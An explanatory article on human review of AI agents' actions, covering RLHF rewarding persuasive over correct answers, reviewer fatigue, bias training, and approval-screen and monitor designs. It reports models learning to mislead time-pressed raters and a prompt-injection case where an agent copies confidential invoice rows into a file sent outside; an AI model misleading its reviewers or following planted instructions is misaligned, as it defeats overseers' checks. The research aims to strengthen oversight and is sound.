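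Developers commonly use human judgements to train language models. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several answers to the same task and people say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly. The procedure doesn't require anyone to establish whether an answer was correct. If a rater prefers a wrong answer because the explanation reads well, training makes both the wrong answer and the explanation more likely.

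Some simple algebra shows when this matters. Suppose a model's reward is simply its overall approval rate, with wrong work counting as work that people should block. If p is the share of its work that is correct, and L and U are again the legitimate and unsafe approval rates, the reward is

p × L + (1 − p) × U

If the model does correct work one percentage point more often, the reward rises by L − U points. If it writes accounts that raise the unsafe approval rate by one point, the reward rises by 1 − p points. A one-point increase from persuasion therefore raises the reward more than a one-point increase in correct work whenever 1 − p is greater than L − U.

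If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, 1 − p is 0.3. An alert reviewer might approve 95 per cent of the correct work and 10 per cent of the wrong work. Each extra percentage point of correctness then raises the approval rate by 0.85 points, while each extra point of persuasiveness raises it by only 0.3. A tired reviewer might approve 95 per cent of the correct work and 75 per cent of the wrong work. An extra point of correctness then adds only 0.2 points, less than the 0.3 from persuasiveness, even though the model hasn't changed.

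The formula also suggests that the risk is smaller when a model is usually right. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, a one-point gain in persuasion adds 0.02 points, because little of its work is wrong. The incentive to persuade is strongest on tasks that the model often gets wrong and people find hard to check. It also matters whether persuasion or correctness is easier to learn, which the formula doesn't cover. Writing a clearer paragraph may well take less training than fixing a subtle bug.

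Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on reading comprehension and programming questions, without asking them to mislead anyone, then had people with limited time judge whether the answers were correct. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

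The models were small for 2024, and they answered questions rather than using tools to carry out tasks. The time limits also mattered, because a rater who can't finish checking has to rely mostly on the model's account. The result is therefore a poor guide to careful expert review, but a better guide to how someone reviews forty requests a week.

### The oversight feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue and training could reinforce each other. A tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts any fluent rationale. If a developer treats those approvals as evidence of success, later systems may produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. These give the next reviewer less reason to think. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

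| Part of the loop | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated approvals wear reviewers down | Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer planted dangerous commands later in a session | Measured, with doubts about when the commands appeared |
| Tired reviewers accept fluent accounts | Rationales raised reliance in the experiments by Lane and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues, neither of which tested fatigue | Partly measured |
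| Approvals become a training signal | Developers train on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that they use routine approval clicks | Conjecture for approval clicks |
| Training then produces more persuasive accounts | Wen and colleagues found this for answers to questions | Measured, but not for agents |
| More persuasive accounts weaken later review | No experiment has followed reviewers across successive systems | Conjecture |

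The algebra above makes the first half of the loop more plausible. As reviewers tire and U rises towards L, the reward for correct work shrinks towards zero. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. If they also approved 97 per cent of the harmless ones, a model trained on their decisions would gain only about a tenth of a percentage point of approval for each extra percentage point of correct work.

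The weakest part is the use of approvals as a training signal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies often evaluate deployed agents by task completion, disapproval rates and other user behaviour. But these metrics affect a model less directly than a reward does. A developer who never trains on approval clicks, or who trains on them only after auditing a sample, would largely break the loop. Tired reviewers would still let bad actions through, but their clicks wouldn't shape the next model.

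Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further reason not to count on human feedback to correct such problems. The change probably also weakens this particular loop, since a reviewer's fatigue can't corrupt feedback she didn't give. But the judging models may also favor fluent text, so a similar problem could arise without any human involvement.

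Researchers could test the loop directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would show comparable reviewers the same wrong actions, described by successive versions of an agent, and measure whether the unsafe approval rate rises from one version to the next. Until someone does this, the loop is a reasonable warning about how developers use approval data, but not an established explanation of why today's agents write the way they do.

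### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Agents' explanations may still help reviewers. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that study after study has found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose work it describes, suggest this is because people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, people had little reason to check it.

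Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of requests like the office manager's should be blocked, and that a wrong approval takes ten hours to repair. A check that always catches the problem then saves an average of 0.02 × 600 minutes, or 12 minutes. She would need an hour to search the server herself, so that isn't worth doing for an ordinary request. If the agent's account links to a list of the files in the backups, and she can find the year's accounts there in one minute, the check is worth making. The claim that the backups are "the safest to remove" doesn't save her this time, because she would have to redo the comparison to test it.

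This could explain part of the pattern at MIT Solve. Screeners can check a claim that there is no prototype against the application, and for factual rejections like this, adding a rationale didn't make them more likely to follow the AI. When they had a rationale, screeners who clicked around the application more were also more likely to overrule these rejections. When the AI claimed that an application wasn't good enough, screeners had nothing definite to look up, and they seem to have relied on the rationale instead of their own judgement. Checking may not have caused the overrides, though, since screeners who already disagreed may have clicked around to find support.

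Whether an explanation covers both sides also matters. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a fact-checking study in which people relied less on wrong AI predictions when they saw evidence both for and against the claim. An approval request usually presents only the case for the action. Adding the case against it would take little work, but the agent would still choose what went into it. That is a reason to show reviewers some evidence that doesn't pass through the agent.

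Useful explanations can also go unread. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made lending decisions with the help of an AI's risk predictions. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these made their decisions more accurate. A reviewer who wants the agent's task finished has a similar motive to avoid opening the details.

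Agents can also report their own doubts. Instead of "the safest to remove", the agent could write "I did not check whether these backups contain records the company must keep." The office manager would then know exactly what to check. This idea has some indirect support. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a classifier's prediction was.

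A classifier's uncertainty is calculated, while a language model's stated confidence is part of the text it generates. Lane and colleagues warn that the percentages GPT-4 gave in their experiment weren't true probabilities and reflected learned ways of expressing certainty. An agent's stated doubts are useful only if they appear more often when it is wrong, which an organisation can check against past decisions. Training an agent on approvals would also discourage it from stating doubts, because a request that admits a gap is easier to refuse.

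## How far does training improve reviewers' judgement?

An organisation can train the person who reads an agent's writing instead of changing what the agent writes. The best general trials show that a single training session can reduce certain biases for two or three months, but those trials didn't train people to resist framing. Physicians who had taken a course in AI still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

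### Four kinds of training

The easiest option is to tell reviewers about a bias. The office manager might read that people approve deletions more readily when the message opens with the benefit. This helps if she didn't already know about the effect and remembers it when a request arrives.

Practice with feedback takes more effort than a lecture. The reviewer judges a set of requests with known right answers, then learns which ones she got wrong and what misled her. People are usually unaware of how biased they are, so seeing her own mistakes may convince her that she is biased when a lecture would not.

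Another approach is to let reviewers see the agent fail during training, before a failure does any harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Watching the agent fail should correct an inflated opinion of it and may also teach reviewers what its errors look like.

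Finally, she can practise the underlying work without AI. If she regularly restored old files herself, she would know which backups hold the accounts and would depend less on the agent's description. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need solid knowledge of a task to take over when automation fails, and that long use of AI weakens this knowledge. They add that experts also rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses a coding agent in an unfamiliar programming language.

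Real courses often mix these methods. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), for example, describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used an application with a built-in chatbot.

### What a single session can do

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared instruction with practice in two experiments, completed by 243 and 238 people. Participants were randomly assigned to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies. The game covered the same biases, but players first made decisions designed to elicit each bias. It then showed them how biased their answers had been and gave them more practice.

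Participants took one test before training and another straight afterwards. They took a third online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. The table shows how far their bias scores fell from the first test.

| Training | Straight afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, experiment 1 | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| Video, experiment 1 | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
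| Game, experiment 2 | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Video, experiment 2 | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

These are large effects for such short training, and roughly three quarters of the game's benefit remained at the follow-up. But neither experiment had an untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. About a fifth of the participants didn't complete the follow-up.

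The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game generally reduced bias more, but it also took twice as long, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

The video taught people to recognise the biases better than the game did, but people who watched it were more likely to commit them than people who played the game. In the first experiment, scores on a 100-point recognition test rose from about 35 to 69 with the video and from about 36 to 59 with the game. An organisation that checks its training with a quiz about biases could therefore choose the course that reduces them less.

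### Does the training carry over to real decisions?

A common objection to such training is that people look out for a bias when they know they are being tested and forget about it at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested this on graduate business students in Paris. The students played the game from the first experiment, which covers confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. They also solved a business case in an ordinary class, without being told it was connected to the game. Some solved the case before playing the game and others after, so the researchers could compare 108 untrained students with 182 trained ones.

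In the case, each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The story and the possible winnings favoured racing. The data showed that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's temperature, but a student could see this clearly only by comparing two graphs with different scales. An approval request can pose a similar problem when its wording favours approval and the decisive fact takes some work to find.

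Of the untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, the worse choice, compared with 58.8 per cent of the trained students. The paper's abstract says trained students were 29 per cent less likely to make the worse choice, but these shares give a relative fall of about 19 per cent. The training clearly seems to have helped, although most trained students still chose to race.

Students had picked their own gaming sessions, so the better decision makers could have signed up earlier. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the difference in case decisions remained after adjusting for those scores and for grades. It was also larger (50.0 against 85.7 per cent) among the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

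Sellier and colleagues also counted the arguments in the students' written answers. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07 among untrained students, but not significantly more arguments against it. If those answers reflect how they decided, the training made them less inclined to build a case for the attractive option but didn't clearly make them better at finding the problem.

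Training could also over-correct, making reviewers less inclined to approve requests that are fine. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* argues that the result addresses this worry, since trained students chose the better option more often. But the better option was also the cautious one, so students who had only become more timid would have improved too. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the effect, which is only indirect evidence on this point. In approval terms, they measured something like the unsafe approval rate but not the legitimate approval rate.

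### Framing was not among the trained biases

The two experiments by Morewedge and colleagues covered six biases, none of which was framing. They were confirmation bias, anchoring, and the tendencies to see oneself as less biased than others, to explain behaviour by character rather than circumstances, to judge probability by resemblance, and to assume that other people feel and think as one does.

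The anchoring results do apply to parts of an approval request. Both the game and the video reduced anchoring, with effect sizes (d) of 0.70 and 0.80 straight after training and 0.63 and 0.66 twelve weeks later. Similar training might therefore help the office manager discount a low risk score at the top of a message.

We have to infer training's effect on framing from how the training worked. Much of it taught people to consider alternatives and evidence against their first answer. A reviewer could apply this to wording by rewriting the request before she decides. For example, she could rewrite "Free up 400 GB of storage" as "Permanently delete the only copies" and check whether her answer changes. The exercise takes little effort and seems likely to help, but she has to remember to do it.

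There are also reasons to doubt how far training helps. Morewedge and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which physicians, like untrained patients, changed their preferred treatment depending on whether they saw survival or mortality rates. Medical school doesn't teach physicians to resist framing, but the result suggests that expertise in a subject doesn't remove the effect. It could also be difficult to persuade reviewers that the effect is a problem, since McKenzie and colleagues found that people often see nothing unreasonable in it.

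The training carried over to kinds of confirmation bias it hadn't covered. The first game taught players about three kinds, while the test covered six. Eight weeks later, players still showed a clear improvement on the untaught kinds (d = 0.65). However, going from one kind of confirmation bias to another is a smaller step than going from confirmation bias to framing.

### Warnings about AI error

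The simplest training for people who use AI is a warning that it makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) tested this in three experiments with a medical setting. In the first, participants were told how often the AI was wrong, as either its accuracy or its risk of error. Those told its risk of error were less likely to follow its wrong suggestions.

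Telling reviewers that an agent is "wrong 20 per cent of the time" gives them the same information as telling them it is "right 80 per cent of the time", so this warning worked partly through framing. A reviewer's caution may therefore depend on how the trainer worded the warning, and a later message about the agent's excellent record could undo that caution.

In the second experiment, a more general warning also reduced people's tendency to pick up the AI's biases. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but participants who had the AI's support still made more errors.

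TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes an experiment in which Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI. They made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

The tasks differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A warning can also make people reject more wrong advice but perform worse overall, if it makes them reject more correct advice too. Suppose a warning lowers the approval rates for harmful and legitimate requests by 10 percentage points each, and 20 of every 1,000 requests should be blocked. The reviewer then approves 2 fewer harmful requests and blocks 98 more legitimate ones. The warning is worthwhile only if one harmful approval does more harm than 49 unnecessary blocks. That could easily be true of payments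 to strangers, but probably not of edits to a draft.

### Physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports some of the most relevant evidence on current AI, from a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were free of errors for half the physicians, while for the other half the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

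Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who received some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The gap in how often their leading diagnosis was right was about 18 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

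The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but I think part of it may have another cause. The physicians given flawed advice on three cases also missed the benefit of good advice on those cases. That benefit was large in a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, where physicians with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those with only conventional resources. If the whole 14-point gap came from the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. On this rough comparison between different groups of physicians, those given flawed advice did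 about as well on those cases as they would have with no AI. Some may have been misled, while others may have rightly ignored the advice and had nothing better to use. A third group with no advice would have separated these explanations.

The related trial also found that the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Trained users evidently left some good advice unused, and a course that taught only suspicion would have made this worse. Even after training, physicians benefited from other help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, on-screen accuracy cues raised AI-trained physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

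### West Point cadets and the public

A longer professional education might do more than a short course. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Both groups were young and had attended university. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own.

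Cadets changed their answer 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for the public. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but the ratio is similar. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by looking carefully, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

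Cadets also responded to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that it had been tested extensively, and 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Good training should produce the sensitivity to reliability that the cadets showed, provided that the description of the testing is true.

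But we can't conclude that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, and they expect to use such systems in their careers. The cadets took the survey in 2025, after several years of public experience with chatbots, while the public took it in 2022. Cadets also had less need for advice because they were much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is close to guessing.

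The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. This makes task skill alone a less likely explanation, but they can't adjust for everything that leads someone to West Point, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved the training caused the difference. A causal test would have to assign comparable cadets to different training, or test the same people before and after it.

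Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. I doubt these figures, which would otherwise suggest that the cadets' caution didn't make them reject more good advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four ninths of them, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to count trials in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, where keeping that answer isn't a rejection. If so, the study provides little evidence about whether cadets reject good advice.

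### Learning from the system's failures

A reviewer may know that an agent makes mistakes and still not check its work. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). On this view, a reviewer checks less because other work seems to need her attention more. Encountering agent failures during training could make errors feel likely enough to look for.

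Failure training has some indirect support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits the idea that visible failures keep people alert, but it doesn't show that people stay alert once the failures stop, as failure training requires.

Brief exposure to errors may not improve reviewers' judgement. In a study by Beck and colleagues, workers checked emissions figures, and showing them three wrong answers at the start made no meaningful difference. Three may be too few, and reviewers can't learn from errors they don't notice. Training that uses errors should therefore tell reviewers what went wrong and which evidence would have revealed it.

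The choice of failures used in training also matters. If every bad request contains the word "delete", reviewers may learn only to look for that word. A better set would include harmful actions described in harmless terms, and some acceptable actions described in alarming terms.

### Unfamiliar requests and tired reviewers

A trained reviewer can respond to a request that nobody foresaw more easily than a fixed procedure can. Suppose a checklist asks whether an action deletes the only copy of a file, and the agent proposes cutting the server's backup retention period from two years to six months. The change itself deletes nothing, so it passes the checklist, but that night the server will automatically remove backups older than six months. A reviewer in the habit of asking what will be different tomorrow could catch this. The Paris experiment offers some support for this view, because the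 racing case looked nothing like the exercises in the game.

The effect of training weakens with time, however. In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, the game's effect on confirmation bias fell by nearly half in eight weeks, from a d of 1.09 to 0.58. In Paris, 63.2 per cent of students who had trained more than six weeks earlier chose to race, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who had trained within the previous eleven days. That difference could be chance, but the longer-delay group had only 57 students, so a meaningful decline remains possible. Refresher sessions every two or three months are a sensible guess, although neither experiment tested repeated training.

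Training might also improve reviewers' decisions early in a session without doing much for the later ones. Anthropic's paid testers blocked far fewer planted commands late in a session than early on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise signs of fatigue, but this helps only if a tired reviewer still notices the signs and can then stop work.

Over-correction is the easiest fault to build into a course by accident, because trainers use many bad examples, while a realistic set would consist almost entirely of harmless requests. Suppose half the requests in training are harmful, and one warning sign is seven times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. Seven out of eight training requests with that sign are then harmful, and blocking all of them looks like good judgement. If only 2 per cent of requests at work are harmful, a reviewer who still blocks every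 request with that sign will be wrong seven times out of eight. Training should teach reviewers to treat the sign as a reason to investigate, and their feedback should count the legitimate requests they block as well as the harmful ones they approve.

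## What should a reviewer be shown before approving an action?

Both of the office manager's backup messages contained every fact she needed, but in longer tasks the decisive fact may not be in the request. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and follows them by copying individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file would break the user's rule only because of the invoice rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

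The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which calls this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. The paper proposes an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes both kinds easier to see.

### How the consent ledger works

The ledger follows four design rules. First, it shows the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on her memory. Second, it shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of the agent's calls and not from the agent's description of them. If any of these changes after she approves, the system checks again. Third, it states the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. For the invoices, the screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor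 would receive it. Fourth, it links each statement of combined effect to the recorded steps that support it, and marks any gaps in the record.

The reviewer has to work out that the transfer is forbidden by comparing its stated effect with the restriction quoted at the top of the screen.

A recorder outside the agent logs every tool call, with its inputs and effects. A second program uses this log to track where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, that file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it:

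ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

A new file's ancestry includes at least the ancestries of all its inputs. If the agent copies report.csv to a file with a more innocent name, the copy still descends from the raw rows. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it keeps an ancestor even if none of its content survives. But a file of totals also descends from the raw rows, so ancestry alone can't distinguish the report the user wanted from the one she prohibited. To tell them apart, the system also needs to know whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

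Before an action runs, a monitor compares the action's projected effect with the restriction. It returns "violation" if the record shows that the action would break the restriction, "unknown" if the record is too incomplete to tell, and "allowed" otherwise. For example, sending report.csv is a violation if the recorder logged the agent copying the rows, but the verdict is unknown if the agent built the file with a tool the recorder can't log. The reviewer should block a violation, but should open the file before deciding on an unknown.

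### Results from four approval screens

The paper tested the screen with 80 volunteers, 20 on each of four versions. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
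| Log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised by the four rules | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and a further 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. The researchers also hadn't preregistered their analysis.

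The case for organising the evidence is a little stronger on speed. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. They also answered more questions about the situation correctly (81.7 per cent compared with 76.7 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance.

The ledger showed no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files, and the paper suggests adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

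The approval rate for legitimate requests matters more than it appears to in the table, because harmful requests are much rarer at work. If 20 of every 1,000 requests should be blocked and these rates held, reviewers with the plain prompt would approve 11 harmful requests and block about 82 legitimate ones. Reviewers with the ledger would approve about 5 harmful requests and block about 139 legitimate ones. They would therefore block roughly nine more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one they stopped. That is worthwhile for confidential invoices but not for edits to a draft. The rates would probably change somewhat, since people who rarely see harmful requests tend to become more willing to approve.

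### More discerning or more cautious?

Unsafe and legitimate approvals both fell from each screen to the next, so the richer screens may only have made people refuse more. Signal detection theory can measure reviewers' caution separately from their ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. It assumes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of how safe it is, that these impressions follow one bell curve for legitimate requests and another for harmful ones, and that she approves when the impression passes her threshold.

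Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In terms of the legitimate and unsafe approval rates, L and U:

d′ = z(L) − z(U)

c = −½ × [z(L) + z(U)]

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and it is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, describes the threshold. A negative c indicates a leaning towards approval, which weakens as c nears zero. For the ledger, z(0.858) is 1.07 and z(0.242) is −0.70, so d′ is 1.77 and c is about −0.19.

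| Screen | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Log | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | −0.19 |

By these figures, people with the richer screens were both better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones and less ready to approve. If people with the plain prompt had become as cautious as those with the ledger but no better at telling the requests apart, they would have approved about 33 per cent of the harmful requests and 79 per cent of the legitimate ones. People with the ledger did better on both counts, approving 24 per cent and 86 per cent.

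The increase in caution (c) is better established than the improvement in discrimination (d′). The difference in d′ between the ledger and the log is only 0.17, and its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 0.27 even if all the decisions were independent, which they weren't. On the same assumption, the difference in d′ between the ledger and the plain prompt, 0.52, is just under two standard errors, while the corresponding change in c is about four.

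These calculations also pool everyone who used the same screen and so ignore differences between people. For example, two hypothetical reviewers could each have a d′ of about 2, with one approving 98 per cent of legitimate requests and 50 per cent of harmful ones, and the other approving 50 and 2 per cent. Their average rates are 74 and 26 per cent, which give a d′ of only 1.3. If people varied more in caution with one screen than with another, the pooled d′ could differ between the screens even if each person discriminated equally well with both. An organisation with enough decisions per reviewer should calculate d′ and c for each person.

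### Clearer traces and false confidence

Other attempts to make an agent's work easier to review have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft on Magentic-UI, an agent system that can browse the web, run code and edit files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

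In the first study, participants found the existing display, which lists each step with the agent's commentary, long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

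The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the steps, a written answer with citations, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the citations and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

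Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan, such as "find the price list, then add up the tickets", without showing that the agent made up one of the prices. But participants struggled when they couldn't see the process. With the checklist, they went back to the full trace more often than with either of the other summaries and took longer overall.

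The final design therefore put the checklist beside the full trace, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the existing display. Accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, a difference Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the existing display.

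The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the old display. The study is too small to rule out a real benefit, but it offers no sign that the new display helped people catch more errors.

Two later studies are more encouraging. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished agent runs into graphs of connected steps and tested them with 20 people. Participants understood the work better and found more errors than in a prompt-only condition, but they succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. Some of the benefit may have come from extra information rather than the graph's layout. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), another 20 people reviewing excerpts from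 coding sessions located errors faster and more accurately in a visual trace than in the coding agent's ordinary log.

The Microsoft checklist made people surer of their mistakes and the consent ledger did not, perhaps because the checklist's ticks could be wrong, whereas the ledger's statements in the 80-person study were all correct. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement according to its own trace, so the tick was wrong if the trace was. People's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. Neither study tested what happens when a well-organised screen based on an independent record is wrong. The ledger's designers recommend that experiment, since reviewers may put too much trust in a summary that sounds certain.

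### Evidence recorded independently of the agent

An incident from the first Microsoft study shows why the source of the evidence matters. A participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant needed a count read directly from the cart, because a better layout for the log would still have shown the wrong number.

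For the backup request, the equivalent is a list of affected files that the server produces itself. Suppose the office manager had told the agent at the start to keep a full year of accounts. A screen that followed the ledger's rules might then read:

Suppose an agent asks to permanently delete the backups from before 1 March (400 GB). The reviewer should be shown that request and their own earlier instruction, "Keep a full year of accounts." They should also be told that the server would lose accounts from the past year, that no other copies exist, and that the record contains no check that tonight's jobs need this space.

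The last line lets her ask about the agent's most persuasive claim, that tonight's jobs will fail. If she had never given the instruction, the screen could not show it and she would have to remember the rule herself. In a test of the ledger's monitor, removing the comparison with the user's restriction cut detection of cumulative violations from 86 to 38 per cent.

Useful evidence is often already in the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72 per cent of failed runs, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error, and that in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The approval screen could show an agent's claim next to the recorded fact that conflicts with it. Such contradictions are easier to find after a failure, though, and a live system that flagged every apparent conflict might produce many false alarms.

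No single piece of evidence suits every request, either. The same study examined 44 runs in which a checking step passed faulty work. In some, the checker should have traced a claimed fact to its source. In others, it should have inspected the files or website directly, or checked whether the agent was doing the task the user had requested. A review screen that always shows the same kind of evidence could easily cover only one of these checks.

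An independent recorder also makes mistakes. In a test with 120 violations and 120 harmless actions, the ledger's monitor flagged 107 of the violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also flagged 5 of the harmless actions, so about 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. If only 2 per cent of actions were violations, the same rates would produce about 18 correct alarms and 41 false ones per 1,000 actions, so fewer than a third of alarms would be correct. The harmless test cases were designed to resemble the attacks, so ordinary work might trigger fewer false alarms. When part of the record was missing, the monitor detected only 64 per cent of cumulative violations.

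The monitor can also block actions without human review. In tests with two small language models as agents, automatically blocking violations and unknowns cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These were scripted attacks on weak agents, but the reduction was larger than any of the four screens achieved with human reviewers. The paper suggests that software should block violations it can clearly identify and send the unknowns to a person, stating what evidence is missing. The reviewer would then get fewer requests, and they would be ones her judgement can help decide.

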